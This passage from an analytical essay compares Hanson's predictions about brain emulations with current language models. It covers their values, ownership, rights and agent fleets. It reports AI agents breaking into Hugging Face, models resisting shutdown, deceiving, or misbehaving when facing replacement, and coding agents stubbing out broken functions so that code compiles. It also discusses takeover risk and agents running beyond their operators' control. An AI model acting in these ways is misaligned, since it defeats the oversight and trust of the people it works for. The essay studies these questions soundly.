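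Sudden replacement may therefore not require ems. If language models can't do many jobs because they lack the same ability, such as remembering things for months, a developer who supplies it could open all those jobs to automation at about the same time. Hanson's expectation of gradual change is more likely to hold if each job requires a different missing ability.

Adoption can also be slow because users don't know where a model is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an information problem, in which users see a model's average quality but need to know how well it will do on their own task. In a simple picture, the things a model knows are points scattered at random along a line, and it has to guess in the gaps between them. If the average gap is one unit long, a random question falls in a gap that averages two units, because more questions fall in longer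 gaps. More training shortens all the gaps without changing this ratio.

### The human yardstick

One objection is that models look jagged only because people measure them against human abilities. A lawyer can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head or read a thousand contracts in an hour, so her abilities would look uneven if measured against a language model's. This is a fair point about the word "jagged", because Hendrycks and colleagues' categories come from statistics on people, and another kind of mind's abilities need not group in the same way.

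The objection is weaker when the question is whether a machine can take over someone's job. Most jobs were designed for people, so they require the mix of abilities that people usually have. Employers also rely on abilities going together. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also remember an appointment, but a model's exam result doesn't support that inference. The consultants in the 2023 experiment did worse with GPT-4 on a task that looked much like the ones where it helped. Firms can redesign jobs around what models do well, but this takes time, and ems wouldn't require it.

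### Whether the gaps are closing

GPT-5's total score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests was more than double GPT-4's, but its abilities were slightly more uneven. The standard deviation of the ten ability scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 because seven abilities improved while speed and both kinds of long-term memory stayed the same.

Individual gaps can close quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in about six months. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer model improved even on robot tasks it was not specifically trained on.

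Some of this progress may be narrower than it looks, because developers can train for a test once its format is public. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. Guanghan Ning also tried it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. It improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

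The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who worked on the 2023 consulting experiment, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Some of its remaining weaknesses are hard to turn into a test. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found the model behind Fable 5.2 highly capable at reviewing scientific literature but prone to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered. An em of an experienced scientist would have her judgment from the start, but developers have to find a way to train it into a language model.

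## Whose values the models carry

An accurate em has the values of the person it copies, so people who knew that person can describe them. A language model doesn't copy a particular person, so people have to judge claim 5, that it carries human values, from its answers and conduct.

A model's answers about values can differ from its conduct. A con man knows what honesty is, since he has to seem honest. He also praises it, and may return a dropped wallet while a customer is watching. The customer can't tell from any of this whether he will stay honest when he could gain from a lie and nobody would find out. Similarly, a model might know human values without expressing them, or express them in conversation without acting on them under pressure. Language models clearly know a lot about human values, because they couldn't predict the text of novels or court judgments otherwise. People disagree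 mostly about whether those values govern what the models do.

### Inherited or alien

Hanson thinks AIs will have human values because people will want them to. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) uses "genes" for anything that codes for behaviour, whether in DNA or in culture. It argues that people want AIs to share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to value things like friendship, music, law and liberty. AIs that help build newer AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on. Hanson therefore calls future AIs humanity's descendants and considers it a mistake to fight them for being strange.

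The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from AIs fitting into the human economy to AIs sharing human values. A bank can know that a cashier suits the job without knowing whether he would steal if the cameras failed. Hanson also expects law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that they would still work if AIs held most of the hard power.

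Hanson's claim, though, is partly a comparison with future humans, whose values he also expects to drift far from today's, mostly through competition and chance. He therefore sees a special fear of AIs as prejudice in favour of one's own group. Carlsmith answers that if future humans would create a worthless world by today's standards, people should worry about them too. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson conceding that AIs other than ems "could be stranger, and thus even more culturally distant".

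Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the strangeness is already there under a humanlike surface. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the book's website, develops Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model to an actress. An actress who learns to predict what every drunk in a bar will say doesn't become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They add that people can predict an angry friend by feeling some anger themselves, but only because human brains are built alike, and a language model doesn't start out with anything like a human brain. They think even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be acting out that kindness.

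The argument is convincing about drunkenness, which interferes with predicting anything, but less convincing about kindness. Pretraining does discourage a base model from having one set of values throughout, because a model that was kind in every sentence would predict cruel characters badly. Post-training, however, doesn't reward a model for predicting cruel people accurately. The coin test by Marks and colleagues suggests that after post-training, the Assistant's preferences can spread into text the Assistant isn't writing. The model may therefore take on some of the Assistant's values, as an actress who plays one kind part for the rest of her career may take on some of its habits.

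In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data helps a little, because it makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking and might leave some drives vaguely related to them. They compare this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but still leaves them hopeless.

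Carlsmith is less pessimistic in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which shaped people without making them care about spreading their genes. Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have made people care about this directly, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model has concepts of honesty and harm before developers start to shape its character. It could understand them and not care, but developers can build on that understanding. He also complains that pessimists count strange failures as evidence that AIs are hard to align with human aims, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is easy. Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very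 strange to anyone who really understood them.

### Which humans

If a model expresses human values, they have to be some people's values rather than others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers steered the models towards particular groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The models poorly reflected the opinions of several groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

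Outside America, how closely models resemble people depends on the country. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues found that models' performance on psychological tasks was most like that of people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. The resemblance decreased with cultural distance from those societies (r = −0.70).

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, but the pattern has lasted. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) collected a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages and compared them with large international surveys of values. The judgements changed with the language, but the changes didn't preserve the moral differences between countries, and the answers still fitted WEIRD countries best.

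These results suggest that the models aren't representative, but claim 5 doesn't require them to be. An em of an 80-year-old widow would also disagree with most demographic groups, but her values would still be human. The em economy would draw on a narrow sample too, since Hanson expected about a thousand highly productive people to supply most of its workers. The personalised model Branwen proposes would instead start from a single user's values.

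### Choosing between outcomes

Opinion polls ask about one issue at a time, so a model could answer each question plausibly without having any overall priorities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such priorities by making 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

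They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. The utility varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a model's choices contradict one another, no set of utilities will predict them well. More capable models fitted the formula better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would give a cycle in a quarter of such triples, and the largest models gave one in fewer than 1 percent.

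The utilities also predicted some choices outside the A-or-B format. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop real value systems, and that these become more alike as the models improve, probably because developers train them on much the same text.

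Consistent values aren't necessarily human ones, however. A machine that cared only about paperclips could be perfectly consistent, and people often aren't. The content of the preferences is more informative, and some of it resembles what people prefer. Larger models discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, as people tend to. They also disfavoured outcomes that would give them coercive power. Larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their own values. Most people are reluctant too, but this reluctance is a problem in a system that developers want to correct.

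The result that attracted most attention was about human lives. The researchers fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

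Because the curve is logarithmic, a mild preference can produce a ten-to-one rate, even though that rate sounds like contempt for Americans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.2 for both countries and every outcome has a variance of 1. At a ten-to-one rate, the model would then pick one Japanese life over one American life about 63 percent of the time. It would also pick ten American lives over one American life only 63 percent of the time. Nationality therefore affects the choice as much as a tenfold difference in numbers does, which may be very little. Someone who cared properly about numbers would need a much stronger national bias to reach the same rate.

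### When the question changes

The ranking of lives also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared lives from different countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option in the middle, GPT-4o used that option to value the lives equally. It again ranked the lives by country when given a four-point scale with no neutral option.

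A polite person with a prejudice might behave the same way, declaring everyone equal until forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o may deny having a preference when asked outright. But a truly indifferent person forced to pick will also show small, meaningless leanings. Mazeika later said in an online discussion that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one. So the unequal weights seem to be a snap reaction that the model corrects when it can reason first, a pattern many people would recognise in themselves. A system that made quick decisions with no neutral option could still act on the unequal weights.

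Phrasing and context also affect models' answers. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking a moral question in several ways reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing hides. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context of its deployment. If so, an exchange rate measured with a bare prompt may not apply to the same model deployed as, say, a customer service agent.

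People's values also shift with the question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the choices that people and models make when a dilemma has two options and when it has four. In dilemmas where the chooser has to act, both groups moved away from options that expressed truthfulness, care or justice and towards ones that expressed wisdom and cooperation. They differed over freedom, which people chose much more often once they had four options. In dilemmas about giving advice, models moved away from freedom much more sharply than people did. A model sorted the options into values, so the categories are open to doubt. Still, the comparison shows why instability alone is poor evidence of an alien mind, since an em would be unstable in the same ways as its original.

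### Questionnaires, advice and work

Studying real conversations avoids some of the artificiality of forced-choice tests. In a 2025 study, "Values in the Wild", Anthropic analysed about 308,000 conversations in which its model Claude had to make a judgement. It found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies, and the most common were ones expected of an assistant, such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude strongly supported users' expressed values in about 28 percent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 percent. A good human assistant might have a similar record. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and most of the conversations gave Claude no reason to behave badly.

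Models show more of a slant when they advise on personal problems. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested several models on dilemmas from Reddit and found that they consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. If that pattern held, someone deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ageing parent would hear somewhat more in favour of the job. Many people would give the same advice, so the slant is recognisably human, though not everyone shares it.

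*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models and 47 Americans expressed on a questionnaire with their choices in such dilemmas. Respondents rated how closely they resembled the people described in short portraits. The questionnaire covers ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz considers nearly universal, including security, benevolence and power. The dilemmas also came from Reddit, and each had four possible responses that expressed different values.

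The study gives direct evidence that models can interpret human values. When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models to pick the response that expressed it, the models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. Two human experts averaged 91.3 percent on a small sample. The models' accuracy fell slightly when they had to play a person who held the value. Huang and colleagues call this a resistance to role-play. A realistic performance might also score lower, because people don't always act on their values.

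Questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with choices, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Models therefore share with people a gap between professed values and choices, and an em would inherit it. The choices were themselves answers to multiple-choice questions, so they show what a model recommends more than what it would do.

The models differed from people much more in how little they varied from one another. On the dilemmas, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, whether their developers were American or Chinese, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this gap is due to chance, because each person answered about 107 dilemmas, whereas most models answered 15,000 in five wordings, which averages out the noise. Two language models had also written all the possible responses, and may have made some values sound more attractive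 than others. Even so, the models' average choices correlated with the people's at 0.99. The models resembled the average person closely and each other even more closely, much as the digital twins did.

Tests of agents give evidence closer to how models act. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 394 simulated settings and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, with no mention of the conflict in the instructions. Hypothetically, an agent might find private information about a customer that would help the customer's family. For each task, the researchers prepared two courses of action, one favouring each value, and a model scored the agent's behaviour against both. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules.

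The 14 models in this study again resembled one another. In one set of values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14, and family loyalty ranked in the top two for ten. On a personality scale, honesty and humility ranked near the bottom for 13. The rankings come from conflicts between values, so a low rank means that the agents usually favored the other value. A low rank for honesty doesn't mean that they often lied.

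Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the two forms produced very different profiles. Comparisons across studies suggest the same difference, though less clearly because the models differ. The chatbots in *Knowing But Not Doing* rated benevolence among their highest values on the Schwartz questionnaire, whereas agents facing conflicts between Schwartz's values tended to put it in their bottom three. Changing the harness also changed the agents' profile, and written instructions for particular skills changed it more. New software doesn't usually change a person's priorities, although people also behave differently at work than in a questionnaire.

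Agents can similarly lose track of their users' values. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that stating a user's values changes how a web agent reasons and what it chooses, but that the agent remains highly sensitive to whatever stands out on the page. A human shopper who cares about the environment may also be swayed by what stands out.

### Values under pressure

None of these tests puts much pressure on a model. A harder test would make a value conflict with something training has rewarded, such as finishing the task or scoring well, and give the agent a chance to break the rule unnoticed. There is much less evidence of this kind, and a good deal of it comes from accidents, like the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Those agents' models could certainly have explained why burglary is wrong, but the agents broke in anyway.

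Carlsmith had examined earlier cases of models misbehaving, including by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, and thought most of this behaviour served goals that a person could easily recognise, such as completing the task, being helpful, or staying true to a character the model had taken on. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, but some chains of thought from tests of scheming gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind. A recognisable goal is also weak evidence that a model has human values, because a person with the same goal would usually want many other things too, such as staying out of prison.

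The evidence therefore supports claim 5 well for models' knowledge of human values and fairly well for the values they express, though they express a narrow and unusually uniform selection. It doesn't establish that these values hold when acting on them would disadvantage the model. Studies of emergent misalignment give a particular reason for doubt, since a small amount of training on a narrow task can replace a decent character with a hostile one. An em's values could also change under pressure, but its employer could use the original person's whole life as a guide to how they might change.

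### Whether human values would be enough

Human values wouldn't make a powerful machine safe. People with the ordinary range of human desires have started wars and starved their own subjects, usually after removing everyone who could stop them. An em of an admirable person, running a thousand times faster than her rivals and copied a million times, would have more power than any of those people had.

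One reply is that humanity already depends on humanlike minds. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too, and if people can't, the future is bleak either way. The essay adds that such AIs would need good social motives, and that nobody yet knows how to write code that produces them. The argument is stronger for a society of varied minds than for one mind in charge, because people restrain one another partly by wanting different things, and models that make nearly identical choices would be much worse at restraining one another.

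A more modest reply is that human failings are at least familiar. Auditors check accounts because people steal, and constitutions limit terms of office because rulers cling to power. These safeguards often fail, but they are based on long experience of greed and vanity, and they would apply fairly directly to ems. Nobody has comparable experience with a drive that exists only because it once raised a training score.

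Carlsmith argues that AIs may not need to be so humanlike to be safe. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term aims could ruin the world if it had unlimited power to pursue them, but he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power, rather than AIs meant to rule. Whether an AI refuses depends on its ambition, or how much it wants what power would bring, and on its reasons not to seize power. It may be content with its situation, object to the methods it would have to use, or fear the consequences of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among an AI's many drives, at least one will be open-ended enough to make power attractive. Carlsmith replies that an AI attracted to power may still decide not to seize it, especially if people have closed off the easy routes.

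Carlsmith puts most weight on objections to the act itself. Someone with a firm rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means she will tell five lies later. An AI could refuse to deceive its developers in the same way without having any other human motive. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition programs that identify cats. They can make mistakes no person would, which suggests that they see differently, but they are reliable enough to use.

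However, customers will also want AIs that pursue long-term goals tenaciously. The law will get in the way of an agent that has to make money legally, and a more inventive agent will find more ways around it. Strange motives make this worse because it is hard to predict which unfamiliar situations will lead the AI to abandon its scruples. Carlsmith thinks that relying on alien minds smarter than people to turn down power might work, but would be extremely dangerous, and that anyone who has to do it should stop as soon as they can.

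## Who owns the copies

Claim 6 is that copies work as self-owning agents at subsistence wages. The em of a lawyer, for example, could sign a contract, save part of her pay and sue an employer who cheated her, if the law allowed it. The ownership part of the claim is currently false for language models, because companies own the models and keep the money they earn. But Hanson's reasons for thinking that most ems need not be slaves were mainly economic. If those reasons apply to any productive mind, companies might eventually profit from giving models some independence.

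### Clans

In the em economy that Hanson described, a clan, meaning all the copies of one original, does much of what a family, a union and a bank do for people. Ems trust their fellow copies more than people trust an identical twin, so the clan can negotiate its members' wages, make purchases for them and take responsibility for their debts. It may also buy shares in the firms that employ them.

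Ems can afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, and retiring on slow hardware costs them very little. The short-lived copies that do much of the work, which Hanson called "spurs", cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. He thought ems would see a spur's end as a few hours they had chosen not to remember, not as death. Ems would worry much more about theft, since a thief with a copy could enslave or torture it. Ems who could veto new copies of themselves would feel they owned their lives more fully.

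### Why ems might be free

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, argued that most ems would be slaves. Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, by dividing ownership of a worker into rights over the worker's pain, actions and income. On a galley or a plantation, the owner controlled all three. When work needed judgement or was easy to sabotage, owners often let slaves decide how to do it and keep some of the earnings. Debtors have more freedom than that, and can usually choose a job and a home as long as they keep up the payments. Hanson expected most em jobs to be complex, so he thought full control would make ems worse at them, and that lenders could get most of the benefits of ownership through debt.

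His argument that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery depends on how low they are. Suppose a free em's work sells for *w* and its hardware costs *c*. If slavery reduces output by a fraction *d* and adds a monitoring cost *m*, the owner's profit is

(1 − *d*)*w* − *m* − *c*

When *w* is 1.02 and *c* is 1, a 3 percent fall in output causes a loss even if monitoring costs nothing. But Hanson estimated only that wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost. When *w* is 4 and *c* is still 1, an owner who loses 30 percent of the output still makes a profit of 1.8. Such profits would encourage owners to make more copies until prices fell, and free ems who worked better could then undersell the owners. The argument is therefore good for a mature, competitive em economy but weak for its early years.

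Hanson's historical evidence is mixed. He pointed out that slaves have usually been a minority. He put them at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, but in 1860 they were about a third of the population of the slave states. He also conceded that these historical shares matter less for ems, because if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

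The way ems are made gives them one protection. The first scans would destroy the brain, as Hanson stressed in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, so the people scanned would have to consent; otherwise, scanning them would be murder. He expected volunteers at the peak of successful careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. They would not agree to a scan if they expected to wake up as property.

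### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan (2016) thought that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would never regard ems as human. Whoever made the copies would choose which brains to use and what conditions the copies woke up in. He argued that, apart from law and morality, owners have only one selfish reason not to enslave workers: they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would solve this, because an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish any other copy that did less. In an earlier review on Econlib (2016), Caplan had asked why owners wouldn't mainly copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he saw this as a wonderful outcome for people.

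Such tests would measure an em's permanent abilities, but in Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable* Hanson answered that copies would still differ in training and experience, and that what employers don't know about complex work is mostly something other than workers' permanent abilities. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* he added that the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to ems, and that threats of pain don't motivate those people. A reader of Caplan's post raised the practical difficulty that if an owner checks on the workers once a day, an em running at a thousand times human speed goes unsupervised for about three years of its own time.

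Caplan argued on Econlib that people will stay in charge of business and politics if the new minds are robot-like, but that humanlike minds will probably do terrible things to the people who own everything. Ems would live through many generations in one human year, so even a small risk of revolt in each generation would add up. With a 0.5 percent chance per generation and a hundred generations a year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

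Hanson offered only the "reasonable hope" that ems would hesitate to rob people if both relied on the same courts and banks. That hope depends on ems being free, because an em without savings has no reason to protect the banks.

Language models combine traits that Caplan expected to find separately. They talk like people but mostly work without pay or complaint, which seems to put them on the safe side of his dilemma. But a machine can act against its owner's wishes without having a slave's grievances. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that they wanted freedom.

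### Loyal copies

Some ems might not care about owning themselves. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described groups of related ems whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an em when it was most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. Deletion would also keep the copies loyal, because experience changes people's values and a copy that lasts an afternoon has little time to change. His talk from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

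Some people might accept these terms because they wouldn't regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let these groups outbid ems who wanted to go on living.

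Loyal copies could also protect inventions without courts. A firm that improves an emulation earns little if the improved version copies itself freely and drives wages down, but loyal copies would refrain from doing this. A government could staff its whole police force with copies made from one saved state and keep replacing the officers before their views changed. Shulman recognised that the government might use these officers to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

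Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that property and contracts could provide most of these benefits more cheaply. Before copying, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The em would need to accept a deal, but not be devoted to a group. Hanson also noted that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. A group that kept returning to one saved state would lose much of what its copies had learned in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds.

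### A company's model

The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights (the trained parameters) on servers it controls. Customers send text to the model and usually pay by the token or by subscription. The developer can change the model's character at any time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, restored it for paying users after they complained, and retired it from the service in February 2026. Customers influenced these decisions, but the model had no say in them.

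Hanson's reasons for expecting ems to be free apply poorly to language models. No volunteer negotiates before pretraining begins, and the model starts out as the developer's property. Training also makes the model willing to work, which an employer would otherwise have to achieve through wages or respect. Developers can run the trials that Caplan imagined on any number of copies, without threatening any of them. Caplan's account of ems therefore describes language models better than Hanson's does, at least on ownership.

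Hanson has partly accepted this for AI. In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", an essay that Panickssery (2023) excerpted, he considered a mild revolution in which AIs seized only ownership of themselves. He thought they would gain little, since easy copying would keep their wages near subsistence. By the same reasoning, people would lose little, as long as they kept their other assets.

### Fleets of agents

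Developers now run many copies of a model at once, so we can ask whether the copies work more like a clan or like one of Shulman's superorganisms. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimated that a small team would need a year. Instead, he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 in about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, and spent most of that time reading their output and correcting their instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

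Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two reviewed it, and another corrected it. During one phase, 64 copies worked through about 16,000 errors. A reviewer saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the jobs because he found that a copy was biased toward getting its own code accepted, as a human programmer is.

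About two minutes into the first full run, copies began disrupting one another's work by running commands that affected the shared files. They had the same parameters and the same overall task, which fits Hanson's point that shared values don't guarantee coordination. Sumner banned the commands and divided the work among four separate sets of files. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, copies replaced broken functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long excuses. He also had a test suite with a million checks to catch mistakes the reviewers missed.

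Anthropic also runs agents on a far larger scale, with about 30,000 at once on its main internal platform in 2026. That number doesn't measure how many work together. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a smaller demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours. They proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared results in a common forum, and did much better than two human researchers had in a week.

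Shulman's picture fits these copies well. Each one starts from the same saved state, works for a while and stops. Its parameters don't change while it works, and nobody needs its consent. Hanson's worry about lost learning is also less serious here, because copies can pass on lessons in writing. Sumner's copies all worked from the same guide to translating Zig, which Claude had written after a three-hour discussion with him. Written notes have limits, as Byrnes argued, but copies can share them without merging minds.

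Copies of a model are not loyal to one another, and one may draft a lawsuit while another drafts the defence. They work for whoever is paying, and the developer keeps the revenue, whereas a superorganism would keep its profits and spend them on its own aims. The copies also do not bargain or hold property, as a clan would. They are organised more like machines in a factory, although a manager can instruct them in English.

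### Money and promises

Some of the payment tools an independent agent would need already exist. In 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a system that lets a program pay for an online service with digital currency as it makes the request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, which connect the purchase to a person. But a digital wallet requires only a secret key, which a program can hold, so an agent can control money without legally owning it.

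Agents have also begun to interact with one another. In February 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in *Import AI 443*. He asked what would happen once such agents had a currency to trade in, or started paying people to do tasks for them. So far, though, people have set up the accounts and can close them.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, but it didn't promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. A stored model is more like an em's archive copy than a retired em, who would still be awake and living on savings. The model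 can't enforce these promises and Anthropic can change them, so they give it some protection but no rights.

### A proposal for rights

In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein went much further, arguing that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. They were mainly concerned with human safety. If people can switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, and the AI has goals of its own, each side has a reason to strike first.

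Trade might help prevent war by making peace worth more than a successful first strike. Suppose that peace without trade is worth 3 to each side, a successful first strike is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and a war that both start is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 5 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner no longer pays off. War could still happen if each side expected the other to attack.

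The proposal would work much worse at subsistence wages. If trade adds only 0.5 for the AI, peace is worth 3.5 to it and a first strike is again better. Hanson argues that low wages weaken the motive for keeping slaves, but they also weaken a free worker's motive for keeping the peace. The proposal also requires the AI to want something that money can buy, which nobody has shown for current models.

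A court would also need to know whether the contract's signer was the weights, one running copy, or an agent with its own notes and accounts. Em clans could settle this by taking responsibility for all their members. A language model agent, however, can switch to different weights. Clark noticed agents on Moltbook discussing how it felt when their underlying model changed from Claude to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. In such cases, the person who set up the agent kept its notes and instructions and ran them on another company's model.

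### Laws against personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property or managing a company. The enacted laws mostly confirm existing American law, which doesn't treat AI systems as persons. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that only a human can be the inventor on a patent. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one.

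Companies are already legal persons, which may offer a way around such laws. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up an American limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to follow a program's decisions. The company would own the property, and the program would in effect control it. People would have to start the arrangement, and courts and legislators could block it, but it could give the program much of an owner's practical power without making it a legal person.

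### Open weights

A developer has less control over an open-weight model than over a proprietary one. Clark expects that once open-weight models can run capable agents, the power to restrain those agents through proprietary platforms "drops to zero", and that the agents will spread wherever computing power is available. A developer can't retire a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from changing its character.

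Open weights only transfer control of each copy to whoever runs it. That person can give the copy orders, retrain it or delete it, just as a company can with a proprietary model. In one respect, open weights take a model further from self-ownership. A self-owning emulation would want to veto new copies and prevent theft, but anyone can copy and alter an open model.

A copy with its own digital wallet might earn enough to rent a server and keep running after its operator lost track of it. It would be more like a fugitive than a property owner, because it would have no standing to sue if the hosting company took its money and deleted it.

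## Wages of emulations and the price of running models

The rest of claim 6 is that copies work at subsistence wages. A language model earns no wage, but customers pay for its work. Hanson derived the em's wage from ordinary supply and demand, and much of his reasoning applies to any worker that a company can copy.

### Copying until the wage falls

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a contract lawyer who is an em (he then called them "uploads"). Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her job, spouse or possessions, and she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She therefore agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are high, she agrees even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own hardware.

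Suppose contract lawyers earn $40 an hour, and an em who works equally well costs $1 an hour to run. The first copy earns $39 an hour more than it costs, which easily repays a loan, so lenders will pay for more copies. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down slightly. Even at $2, another copy still earns a surplus of $1. Copying stops when the wage gets close to $1, or to the lowest wage any capable em will accept, if that is higher. This holds even if most ems refuse to copy themselves, because a few willing ones could fill the whole market.

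Ems might insist on some comfort at first. But Hanson expected those who accepted less to become the majority, because they would make more copies of themselves and lenders would seek them out. He thought they would give up only the luxuries that didn't make them more productive.

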